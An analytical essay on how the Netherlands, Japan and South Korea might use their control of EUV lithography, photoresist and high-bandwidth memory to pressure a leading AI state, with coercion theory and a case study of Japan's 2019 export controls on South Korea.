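# Withholding ASML tools, Japanese materials and Korean memory to restrain a leading AI state

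## What the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply to AI chipmaking

The largest AI models run on specialised processors, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centers. No country makes these processors alone. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of those designs. The Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits, Japan makes the light-sensitive chemicals used in that printing, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that sits beside the finished processor. Each of these three products is a chokepoint, meaning that buyers cannot do without it or quickly replace it.

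The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are middle powers, meaning that they cannot match the AI leader (the state with a dominant position in advanced AI) but supply something it needs. In principle, their governments could try to influence how that state develops AI by threatening a cut-off, which is a refusal to let a good or its servicing reach a given buyer. How effective such a threat would be depends partly on where each supply enters the chipmaking process and how long a buyer can last without it.

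### From bare wafer to working processor

Nvidia's Rubin processor begins as a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. A factory builds circuits on it layer by layer. *Integrated Report 2024* (2025), from the Japanese chemical maker Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), describes the steps repeated for each layer. One machine lays down a thin film of material, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A lithography machine then projects light onto the resist in the pattern of a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit design. The light changes how easily the resist dissolves, so a developing fluid removes some areas and leaves others. Etching removes the film wherever the resist has gone, while the remaining resist protects the film beneath it. The factory strips off the leftover resist, adds impurities or metal wiring where the design calls for them, and starts on the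 next layer.

A fault at any step passes to the next, because etching copies whatever pattern the resist holds. A more sensitive resist needs less light, so each costly lithography system can process more wafers. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Message From CEO* presents this as a selling point. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, also held 96% of the market for the tools that apply resist, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which draws on industry data from about 2021.

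The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers estimate the limit with a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines shine 193-nanometre light through water to reach an NA of 1.35, which gives a minimum half-pitch of about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, so their minimum is about 10 nanometres even with a much smaller NA of 0.33.

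Chipmakers can print features smaller than DUV's usual limit by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures. Lin notes that China's SMIC reportedly made its seven-nanometre chips with DUV equipment. But each extra exposure adds coating and etching, takes more time and creates more chances of a defect, and these problems grow as circuits shrink. The newest generations therefore rely more on EUV. (Names such as "3 nanometre" label manufacturing generations, not the size of any one feature.) A 2-nanometre process uses over 30% more EUV layers than a 3-nanometre one, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*, and every added layer uses more resist.

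After the last layer, the factory cuts the wafer into separate chips. At this stage South Korea supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips joined by vertical wires, with a base chip at the bottom that connects the stack to the processor. A packaging plant, usually one of TSMC's, mounts several stacks and the processor side by side on a shared base layer called the interposer. The assembled package then goes into a server.

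Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), an AI processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. It writes a reply one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece it has to read the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A model with 100 billion one-byte weights, all used every time, requires 100 gigabytes of reading per piece. Each data line in Samsung's current generation, HBM4, moves 11.7 gigabits a second, according to a Korean press report (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). An HBM4 stack has 2,048 of these lines, so it delivers about 3 terabytes a second. Rubin carries eight stacks and could finish the reading in roughly 4 milliseconds. A well-equipped server using ordinary memory, at about 0.6 terabytes a second, would need about 160 milliseconds, forty times as long. Operators narrow the gap by answering many users with one pass through the weights,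 and a few designs, such as Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, avoid HBM by keeping data on the processor itself, but most of the world's AI processors do neither well enough to work without HBM.

The three supplies also depend on one another. South Korea's two memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, use ASML's EUV machines to make their most advanced memory, and Japan's Tokyo Ohka Kogyo sells resists for the memory chips, the processor and the interposer. South Korea could not keep its HBM lines running for long without the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan.

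### Who holds each market

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration across layers of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. Leading-edge lithography, with one seller, scores the maximum of 10,000, and HBM, with three, scores 4,174. American antitrust agencies regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

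The index treats each firm as a separate seller, but a government can license the exports of every firm in its territory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the figures are rounded). Those shares produce a score of about 3,900. Counting the two Korean companies as one seller raises the score to about 7,200, which is the relevant figure for judging what Seoul could do.

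Samsung is overtaking its Korean rival SK Hynix in HBM. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported that the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Another bank, UBS, forecasts that Samsung will account for 41% of HBM shipments in 2027 and SK Hynix for 39%. This shift would barely change South Korea's combined share.

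Micron is the obvious alternative for an American buyer, but it would have to multiply its HBM output more than fivefold to supply the whole market, and much of its memory comes from plants in Japan and Taiwan. The industry also has no spare capacity. Revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, rose 369% in a year while shipments grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to start production only in 2028.

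Several companies account for Japan's hold on photoresist. Digital Today cites an estimate that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical together held about 90% of the EUV resist market in 2025. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, repeats a press figure of 95% for Japan as a whole. Both are market researchers' estimates, and the gap between them gives a fair idea of their precision. The market is small. TOK valued worldwide sales of semiconductor photoresist at $2.7 billion in 2024, while chipmakers spent $135 billion on equipment in 2025. Even a steep rise in the price of resist would barely affect the cost of a processor. Akimitsu concludes more generally that the danger with such inputs is losing them altogether.

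Some resist makers are based outside Japan. MarketPublishers, a seller of market research, lists the American firm Qnity and South Korea's Dongjin Semichem among the core producers. But replacing a Japanese resist is slow, because suppliers tune each resist to a customer's process, and a factory has to repeat that tuning with a new supplier. Digital Today reports that Korean substitutes have so far reached only the less demanding EUV layers. Japanese companies have also bought into possible challengers. JSR acquired Inpria, an American developer of a new kind of EUV resist, in 2021, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo has announced an investment in Irresistible Materials, a British resist developer (Irresistible Materials and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, 2026).

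Ownership gives the Japanese government further control. Law360's *Mitsui Joins Bank To Buy Chip Materials Maker For $11.6B* reported in November 2026 that the government-owned Development Bank of Japan had joined Mitsui Chemicals in buying JSR for about $11.6 billion. That control may weaken slightly because JSR is building a plant in South Korea for the new kind of resist, and exports from that plant would fall under Korean export law. The plant is due to open by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce.

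The replacement times below are rough inferences from plant schedules and past development, because no supplier this important has yet left the market.

| Supply | Main firms | Share | Nearest substitute | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% in 2026 (Akimitsu) | None; Nikon and Canon (Japan) sell only DUV and older types | Perhaps a decade or more; ASML took about 13 years from its 2006 prototypes to volume use |
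| DUV immersion machines | ASML | 91%, about 2021 (Lin) | Nikon, 9% | Several years for Nikon to expand |
| EUV photoresist | TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu (Japan) | About 90% in 2025 (Digital Today) | Qnity (US), Dongjin Semichem (South Korea) | Probably several years for the finest layers |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | About 83% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | Micron (US), 18% | 2028 at the earliest, and longer for full volume |

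### A machine, a consumable and a component

Lithography machines are durable, so if ASML stopped deliveries, its customers would keep making chips with the machines they own. They would lose only the ability to expand production or move to finer circuits. Withholding spare parts and engineers too would increase the pressure, because the machines need constant maintenance, but output would decline gradually.

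Chip factories use up photoresist with every layer of every wafer, and it degrades in storage, so nobody can stockpile many years' supply. Once stocks run out, production stops even if all the equipment still works. Withholding photoresist is therefore the fastest way to halt an existing chip factory, but also the least selective, since the same factory may be making chips for phones and hospital equipment.

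High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a component, and each AI processor needs a fixed number of stacks. Without them, a packaging plant can still receive finished processor chips but cannot turn them into products a data center would buy. Cutting off HBM would mainly affect AI, because few other products use it. Withholding tools, materials or memory does not affect installed compute, the AI chips already running in data centers.

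### Export licences and the foreign direct product rule

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled good abroad. To ship a good on the government's control list, a company applies for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions such as a ban on resale. They can also leave the application unanswered, which stops the shipment without a public ban. Controls can extend to software, technical data and repair work. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all run such systems, and would usually cut off supply by withholding licences. The Dutch and Japanese governments already require them for EUV machines and some DUV machines.

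Most export controls cover only goods leaving a country's own territory, but the American foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to some goods that foreign companies make abroad. It applies if the companies used specified American technology or software, or a plant whose key equipment derives from it. The US Commerce Department writes separate versions for particular goods and buyers, including one for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and one for advanced chips bound for China in 2022. The rule could reach very widely because almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools. According to Lin, two American companies account for 91% of one common type of machine for depositing films. ASML's machines also contain American parts. Washington can use the rule to forbid a Dutch or Korean company to sell to other buyers, but not to compel it to sell to the United States. Officials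 could, however, threaten to withhold American parts and software if it refused.

### The AI leader and the other candidate

The United States is the AI leader in late 2026. Its companies build the strongest models, and it hosts most of the computing power used to run such models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues counted the known large AI computing clusters and found about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. These shares are rough, because the data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since. They are also based on where the machines are, which is not always where their owners are based.

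China comes second on that measure and is the only other state with large AI developers, its own chip designers and its own chip factories. It is also more directly exposed than the United States, because a supplier can stop goods on their way to Chinese factories. To restrain the United States, a supplier would mostly have to interfere with deliveries to Taiwan, where the United States gets most of its AI processors. Chipmakers in China bought $49.3 billion of manufacturing equipment in 2025, more than a third of the world total, according to SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association. Taiwan bought $31.5 billion and North America $10.9 billion.

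China is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. According to TrendForce, Chinese factories still depended almost entirely on Japan in late 2025 for the resists that the better DUV machines use, but China aimed to make 40% of its own resist by 2026, up from about 10% in 2024. *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese firms investing more in advanced materials. The Chinese memory maker CXMT increased its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, though it is not yet among the HBM sellers that Counterpoint Research tracks.

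## When control of a supply gives power over its buyer

A government that can hurt a buyer by stopping a shipment may still be unable to change what the buyer does. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, define power as the ability to make a foreign government or firm take an action it would otherwise avoid. By that definition, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have power over the AI leader only if the prospect of losing their goods would make its government accept a restraint it would otherwise reject. Scholars have studied the conditions for this kind of power since the 1940s.

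### Dependence between two countries

The economist Albert Hirschman laid the foundations for studying this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), prompted by Germany's use of trade to pressure its neighbours before the Second World War. Trade benefits both partners, but seldom equally, and the one with less to lose can threaten to break it off. The threat works best on a partner that would struggle to find other suppliers or customers. A large country can therefore direct its trade towards small ones, which come to depend on it far more than it depends on any of them. To measure such dependence, Hirschman devised the concentration index that Akimitsu later applied to the AI supply chain.

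Hirschman called the power to interrupt trade the influence effect. Trade also has a supply effect, because it brings in goods that help a country withstand pressure. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect in current stockpiling of rare earths and in efforts to become more self-sufficient in semiconductors. For a buyer that fears a cut-off, the two effects work against each other, because the trade that makes it dependent also lets it stockpile goods before a dispute begins.

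For decades, researchers estimated dependence from the size of trade flows, without calculating how far each side could replace the other. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, made that calculation for 80 economies and 50 industries. They simulated a break in trade between every pair of countries, 3,160 in all, and compared the two sides' losses as shares of their own economic activity. In the median pair, one country's loss was more than four times the other's. The United States lost less than each of its 79 partners, and China lost less than each of its partners except the United States. In a break with the United States, Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity, while the United States would lose about 1% or less.

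Those figures imply that no middle power could coerce Washington, but they come from a table of 50 industries with no separate entry for lithography. In the model, a buyer can also replace part of a lost supply from other sellers in the same industry, so a chipmaker without ASML could turn to makers of quite different machinery. The results are a better guide to the effects of a dispute over one product growing into a general break in trade, which is the kind of retaliation a middle power has most reason to fear.

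### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) shifted attention from pairs of countries to networks. The title refers to a state using its control over a central point, or hub, in an economic network to coerce or watch others. In many networks, a few hubs have far more connections than anyone else because newcomers tend to join where others already are, large operators have lower costs, and firms with many customers learn faster than their rivals. Businesses build these hubs for profit, and governments later discover that they can use them.

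A government can use this kind of control for surveillance, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or for exclusion, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example of both is SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. A government with access to SWIFT's records can see who is paying whom, and one that can expel a bank from SWIFT can shut it out of much of international finance. Export licensing gives officials both powers to a modest degree. They can refuse a sale, and they learn about a chipmaker's plans from licence applications even when they approve every sale.

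To exploit a hub, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that can give the necessary orders. The United States has had both in finance. It could also monitor the internet, because so much traffic and so many large companies were within its reach, but it had no institutions for ordering those companies to cut other countries off. SWIFT was on the European Union's territory, but financial regulation was so fragmented that the EU could use SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions. Where several states share control of the hubs, they have to act together to exploit them.

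Farrell and Newman expected few states to gain much from this kind of power. They named the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China, though they said others might play a disruptive role. They also excluded markets without a central point of control, such as oil, which has too many sellers for any one of them to shut a buyer out.

Advanced chipmaking has such points. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientist Drezner (2020) explains why relying on one is harder to escape than ordinary dependence on a single partner. A country can often replace a single partner, but if it relies on a hub, every alternative partner may rely on that hub too. An American company that moved its orders from TSMC to Samsung or Intel would still rely on ASML's machines.

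Drezner's essay introduces a volume, which he edited with Farrell and Newman, that refined the theory. Hubs last longer when their technology requires huge fixed investments, because newcomers cannot easily overtake them. They also attract more users when private companies build them, because governments are warier of joining a network run by another state. Both points fit ASML, a private company whose product took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Russia's gas pipelines also required huge investments, but state-owned Gazprom runs the network, which makes other countries warier of relying on it. Drezner judges that Russia's attempts to extract concessions through the pipelines have had uneven results at best.

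The theory explains who can threaten whom better than it explains who gives in. Drezner warns that commentators now describe almost anything as weaponized, and concludes that control of a hub "merely increases the probability of coercion being attempted". By 2020, American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although the threat of penalties had worked on European companies. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to Farrell and Newman's account, which explains a target's response by its place in the network and leaves out its internal politics. In a cut-off of AI chips, the companies that lost money might press their government to settle or persuade it to pay for substitutes and punish the supplier, and a map of the supply chain cannot show which would happen.

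### Threats against allies and threats against rivals

Before scholars began studying hubs, Drezner identified what he called the sanctions paradox. Governments are most eager to use economic pressure on their rivals, who are the least likely to yield. A rival expects more disputes, so it worries that any concession will weaken it in the next one and invite further demands. An ally has less to fear from conceding, but governments are reluctant to threaten their allies.

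The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are all American allies, so the paradox affects a threat against Washington differently from one against Beijing. An American government could give way to The Hague without thinking it had strengthened an enemy, but Dutch ministers would hesitate to make the threat. The three suppliers would be readier to act against China, but Chinese leaders would have more reason to hold out. Drezner argues that hubs weaken this pattern by making coercion easier, so that allies also become possible targets. But his examples are mostly American threats against smaller allies. A small ally threatening a large one still has to consider what it gets from the alliance.

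The larger ally holds in reserve what the British scholar Susan Strange called structural power, which she defined as "the power to decide how things shall be done", as opposed to the power to push another state into a particular act. Dylan applies the idea to ASML in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials. American companies dominate chip design and the software for it. ASML builds its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and the light source comes from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego. Dylan concludes that the United States has escalation dominance, meaning that it can keep raising the stakes beyond what the Dutch could bear.

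That conclusion is stronger for some kinds of retaliation than for others. If Washington stopped Cymer's exports, ASML could not finish the machines that TSMC needs to make American companies' processors, so the United States would deepen its own shortage. Tariffs, financial penalties or a reduced commitment to Dutch defence would not have that drawback.

### How substitution determines the loss

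Economists have turned these arguments into formal models. Clayton and colleagues start from the target's choice between complying with a demand and refusing it. The target complies only if it expects to be better off that way, so the most that anyone can demand is the difference between the two outcomes. A threat increases that difference by making refusal worse. For a threat to withhold goods, the loss is:

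loss = β ÷ (σ − 1) × ln[1 ÷ (1 − Ω)]

Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the withheld goods. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the target can use other inputs instead. β, which is below 1, describes how much output grows when the target uses more of every input. The result is a fall in the logarithm of consumption, which is close to the percentage fall in consumption when the fall is small.

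If the withheld goods account for 1% of spending, β is 0.8 and σ is 5, so that other inputs serve almost as well, consumption falls by about 0.2%. It falls by about 8% if σ is 1.1 and by about 55% if σ is 1.01. If σ is 1 or below, production stops. These figures are only illustrative, partly because the model gives every pair of inputs the same σ. But they show how losing an input as cheap as photoresist could be ruinous, while losing a larger import could hardly matter. Clayton and colleagues similarly argue that ASML's machines give power over China only as long as China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

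Evidence from accidents supports the emphasis on substitution. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly when the input was specialised and hard to replace. Unlike accidents, though, threats usually come with warning. Clayton and colleagues show that firms expecting a cut-off move production home beforehand, which reduces the eventual loss.

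*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses a more general model to examine joint threats, in which a buyer that defies one supplier loses access to several. In the model, a dominant state gains the most power by coordinating punishment across as many relationships as it can. The inputs that help most are widely used, valuable to the target and hard to replace. The model focuses on states such as the United States and China, which can combine technology, finance and trade in one threat. A middle power usually controls only one or two such inputs, so it would need partners to make a similar threat. Even then, the losses would not simply add up. If a lack of memory has already stopped a company from finishing AI processors, a lack of photoresist adds little until the memory returns.

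### Two inequalities

The conditions for a successful threat fit into two short inequalities, one for each side. The buyer yields if

q × L > D

L is the buyer's loss from a cut-off, q is the probability that refusing would bring it about, and D is the value of what the supplier wants the buyer to give up. D includes any disadvantage in later disputes, so it tends to be larger between rivals. The buyer also has to believe that yielding will keep the goods flowing. If it expects the supplier to cut it off anyway, refusing adds nothing to its loss and q is effectively zero.

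The supplier carries out its threat if

G > S + R

G is what the supplier gains by acting, S is its lost sales, including future sales to customers who never return, and R is the harm it suffers from retaliation. The buyer can estimate these quantities too. If it concludes that S and R together exceed G, it will expect a bluff and set q close to zero, and then even a very large L will not change its behavior. A chokepoint makes L large but does not reduce R.

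G is the hardest of these terms to assess. A supplier has to act only after its threat has failed, so the gain must come from something else, such as the buyer giving in later or other governments taking the supplier's next threat more seriously. Clayton and colleagues note that a dominant state, which makes demands of many countries over many years, can justify a costly punishment by its effect on the others. A middle power that expects to make such a threat once in a generation has much less reputation to protect. On the other hand, a government that fears advanced AI might welcome the cut-off itself, because fewer chips would slow development whether or not the AI leader agreed to a restraint. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also make it harder to promise convincingly that supplies would resume.

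### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical case, a supplier demands limits on a buyer's largest AI projects, and the buyer values what it would give up at $50 billion. If the supplier stops deliveries, stocks protect the buyer for the first few months. Losses then rise as the stocks run out, fall as substitutes arrive, and end after two years. For simplicity, the supplier at each point either gives up immediately or continues for the full two years. The buyer at first doubts that the supplier will continue, but becomes more convinced as the cut-off goes on. All the numbers are invented, and losses are in billions of dollars.

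| Time since the cut-off began | Loss in the next three months | Total loss still to come | Buyer's estimate that the supplier will continue | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2 | 90 | 40% | 36 |
| 3 months | 10 | 88 | 50% | 44 |
| 6 months | 24 | 78 | 70% | 55 |
| 9 months | 24 | 54 | 80% | 43 |
| 12 months | 16 | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| 15 months | 8 | 14 | 90% | 13 |

The expected loss exceeds $50 billion only at the six-month point, because the buyer doubts the supplier's resolve before then and afterwards has already suffered much of the damage, which yielding would not undo. At nine months, the buyer is still losing money at the fastest rate of the dispute, but it has less reason to concede because help is coming. A supplier that waited for the buyer's worst month before offering terms could miss its chance.

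The supplier also weighs its own gains and losses. Suppose it values the concession at $30 billion, and each quarter of withholding costs it $1 billion in lost sales and $4 billion in retaliation. If it expects the buyer to yield after six months, withholding makes sense because the total cost would be $10 billion. If retaliation costs $20 billion a quarter instead, the total over the same period would be $42 billion, so the supplier would not start, and a well-informed buyer would know that.

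The supplier's ability to sustain a cut-off matters as much as its initial decision to impose one. If everyone knew that the supplier would abandon the cut-off after nine months, the buyer could lose at most $36 billion. That is less than the concession would cost, so the buyer would wait. The buyer can also stockpile. With another six months of stock, it would lose nothing in the first half-year and only $12 billion in the second, and substitutes would then arrive on the original schedule. Its total loss would drop from $90 billion to $42 billion, too little to make it yield even if the cut-off were certain.

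How quickly the buyer's losses grow depends on what the supplier withholds. They would grow much more slowly without new lithography machines than without photoresist, so the Netherlands would have more time than Japan to convince the buyer that it was serious, but it would also have to hold out for longer.

Using a threat also speeds up the search for substitutes, which reduces L in every later dispute. Farrell and Newman describe how Chinese leaders reconsidered their reliance on foreign chips after the United States moved to cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. For this reason, *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute report, advises middle powers to keep such leverage as a deterrent within alliances and not to use it routinely. That advice suits a government trying to prevent harm to itself, but it is harder to follow for one that wants the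 AI leader to change course, because a demand for change eventually needs a deadline.

### Four tests

Dylan proposes three conditions for a middle power to have leverage: it controls a chokepoint that is hard to replace, using that chokepoint would harm the leading power more than the middle power, and the middle power can withstand escalation. A fourth comes from Farrell and Newman, who require that a state have jurisdiction and capable institutions. These conditions can be used to judge actual disputes and proposals.

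1. **The buyer has no quick substitute.** The relevant comparison is between the time a replacement would take and the time that stocks and existing equipment would last. Other suppliers, smuggling and redesigned products all count as substitutes, even if they are worse or more expensive.

2. **The loss falls harder on the buyer.** Each side's loss should be set against the size of its economy and its ability to bear the cost, since a sum that Washington could absorb might bring down a Dutch government. Passing this test does not guarantee success. A buyer may lose far more than the supplier and still refuse, if it cares enough about what it would have to give up.

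3. **The supplier can survive retaliation.** The buyer may withhold parts that the supplier needs, or it may turn to tariffs, finance or military protection. The supplier has to endure these measures for as long as the cut-off needs to work, which in the invented example is at least half a year.

4. **The supplier has the legal and political power to act.** Its law must cover the product and the buyer, as Japan's did when it tightened licensing of chemicals for South Korea in 2019. Officials must also be able to overrule competing interests. Sim and colleagues argue that this authority has to sit at the centre of government, because trade, security and industry departments each see only part of the problem and cannot settle conflicts between them. A cabinet that has a suitable licensing law but would collapse over lost exports does not pass.

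## Japan's 2019 controls on chemicals for South Korea

In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals used by South Korean chip and display makers. The controls lasted until March 2023. They are the closest precedent for withholding Japanese chip materials to change another government's policy, although Japan never imposed a ban and officially denied that it was applying pressure.

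### The court rulings and the new licences

On 30 October 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel to pay 100 million won, then about $88,000, to each of four Koreans who had done forced labour in Japanese steel mills during the Second World War. The judges voted 11 to 2 (Lee and Lee, 2019, *2013 Da 61381. Compensation for Damages (Others)*). Japan maintains that a 1965 treaty settled claims from its rule of Korea between 1910 and 1945. The court held that the treaty had not ended the labourers' own right to reparation (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Friction likely as Korean court orders Nippon Steel to compensate WWII workers*). A month later, it also ruled against Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Both companies refused to pay, and South Korea's top court ordered the seizure of Nippon Steel's local assets, the Associated Press (2019) reported.

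On 1 July 2019, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced new rules for three exports to South Korea: photoresist; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used mainly in flexible displays. The rules took effect three days later. Until then, exporters had used bulk licences, which last up to three years and leave the exporter to check its own customers. Under the new rules, they needed an individual licence for each contract, and METI did its own check of the customer.

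According to *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls to the Republic* (2019) by CISTEC, a Japanese non-governmental centre for export control, licence applicants had to supply the contract and a certificate that the buyer would not put the chemical to military use or pass it on without consent. The same document gives 90 days as the standard time for a decision. METI also moved the applications from its regional offices to a licensing division at headquarters, according to Baker McKenzie's *International Trade & Commerce* (2019).

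On 2 August, the Japanese cabinet decided to remove South Korea from its list of preferred destinations, effective 28 August. The change was less drastic than it sounded. Exporters lost the simplest kind of bulk licence, but those with strict internal checks could use another kind for almost everything except the three chemicals.

Seoul still retaliated, and within two months a dispute over licences for a few hundred million dollars' worth of chemicals had spread to defence cooperation. In August, South Korea announced that it would end an agreement on sharing military intelligence with Japan, but it suspended that decision in November. In September, it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and took Japan off its own preferred list.

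METI issued its first permit on 8 August. By the start of November it had granted three licences for photoresist, after reviews of 30 to 40 days, and two for hydrogen fluoride gas, after 50 to 90 days, according to CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls to the Republic* (2019). Permits for liquid hydrogen fluoride took longest. METI asked for documents it normally required for countries under United Nations arms embargoes, according to Kwon's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. The producer Stella Chemifa received the first permit for the liquid in November, and its rival Morita Chemical received one on 24 December.

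On 20 December, METI again allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales, while the other two controlled chemicals still required individual licences (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).

### The official reason and Abe's memoir

METI said that "inappropriate incidents" had occurred in exports to South Korea and that Korean officials had long failed to hold talks about them. It refused to describe the incidents. CISTEC, which argued Japan's side, suggested that they might have involved hydrogen fluoride that Korean chipmakers sent to their factories in China. In 2018, the chipmakers sent about 4,000 of the some 36,800 tonnes imported from Japan, which Japanese licences did not allow. The South Korean government had also recorded 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods since 2015. Hydrogen fluoride can serve as a raw material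 for the nerve agent sarin, so an export-control authority had a real concern to raise.

Seoul regarded the measures as retaliation for the court rulings. METI denied this, and Foreign Minister Taro Kono called the two matters "completely separate issues" in a September article (Kono, 2019). Other Japanese leaders had already connected them. On 2 July, Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshihide Suga cited national security but also complained of lost trust after summit talks with South Korea had brought no satisfactory solution, according to another Associated Press (2019) story. The next day, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said Japan could not give preferential treatment to a country that broke its promises.

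Abe was more direct in his 2023 memoir, writing that his government had linked the issues "to make South Korea take the forced labor problem more seriously", as translated in Asia Economy's *Publication of Former Japanese Prime Minister Abe's Memoir*. He still maintained that the measures were formally separate and complied with WTO rules. His account of the link outweighs the 2019 denials because he led the government.

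The official reason made the controls easier to defend at the WTO, whose rules allow exceptions for security, but weakened them as a threat. Officials who claimed to be checking how buyers used the chemicals had to approve applications that raised no concern, and they could not state publicly which concession on forced labour would end the checks. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, also could not give Japan what it most wanted, because he could not reverse a Supreme Court judgment.

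### Measuring the fall in trade

*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, which has two versions (Makioka and Zhang, 2023, 2024), is the most thorough study of the controls. It uses monthly customs data on Japanese exports and on South Korean imports and exports, sorted by product and partner country, along with company accounts to see what happened to production.

Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the affected trade with changes in other trade over the same period. In simplified form, the 2023 version estimates:

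ln(exports) = β × T + fixed effects + error

T is 1 for Japanese hydrogen fluoride going to South Korea from July 2019 onwards, and 0 for other flows. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between markets, anything that affected one product everywhere, and anything that affected all Japanese goods going to one country in a given month, such as a pandemic lockdown. β captures the remaining change in exports, which in percentage terms is 100 × (e^β − 1).

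The 2023 version estimates that exports fell by an average of 87.9% from July 2019 to May 2021 (β = −2.111). The 2024 version estimates a separate effect for each quarter, and its widely quoted fall of 96.8% (β = −3.440) is for the third quarter of 2019 alone, so the two numbers do not conflict. Exports almost vanished at first and then recovered slightly, and the coefficients in the 2023 version imply that they were still about 85% down in early 2021.

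These estimates assume that the affected exports would otherwise have moved in parallel with the comparison group. The economists tested this assumption in several ways. In the 2023 version, the fall remained statistically significant even if the two groups had drifted apart after July 2019 by nine times as much as they ever had before. For the 2024 version, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times on products or countries that Japan had not targeted, and few of these placebo results were as extreme as the actual estimate.

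The study also used the synthetic control method, which compares actual trade with a mix of other trade flows, weighted to match it before the controls. For South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, about 38% of the mix was the same chemical from China and another 38% was related compounds from Japan. Actual imports fell far below the mix after July 2019. The collapse in hydrogen fluoride imports is therefore about as well established as a result of this kind can be.

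Exports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide did not fall. However, the customs category for photoresist is much broader than the controls were. Japan required individual licences mainly for resists used in EUV lithography, which made up less than 1% of the category by quantity, so the data cannot directly show what happened to exports of the controlled resist.

The value of South Korea's resist imports from Belgium rose by 947.5% in the third quarter of 2019, according to the 2024 version, mostly because the price per kilogram jumped. Belgian shipments had averaged less than $6 a kilogram in 2018, while EUV resist costs about $3,500 to $4,400. Makioka and Zhang infer that Belgium had started sending EUV resist, the controlled kind. This fits press reports that Samsung was buying from a joint venture between Japan's JSR and the Belgian research centre IMEC, which would mean a Japanese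 company was supplying from Europe a material that Japan controlled at home.

South Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride also rose by 281.5% from the United States and 144.2% from Taiwan, but from a low base. At 2018 values, the two increases together would have replaced less than a quarter of the lost Japanese sales. Some of the American supply may have originally come from Japan, since Japan's exports of the chemical to the United States nearly doubled.

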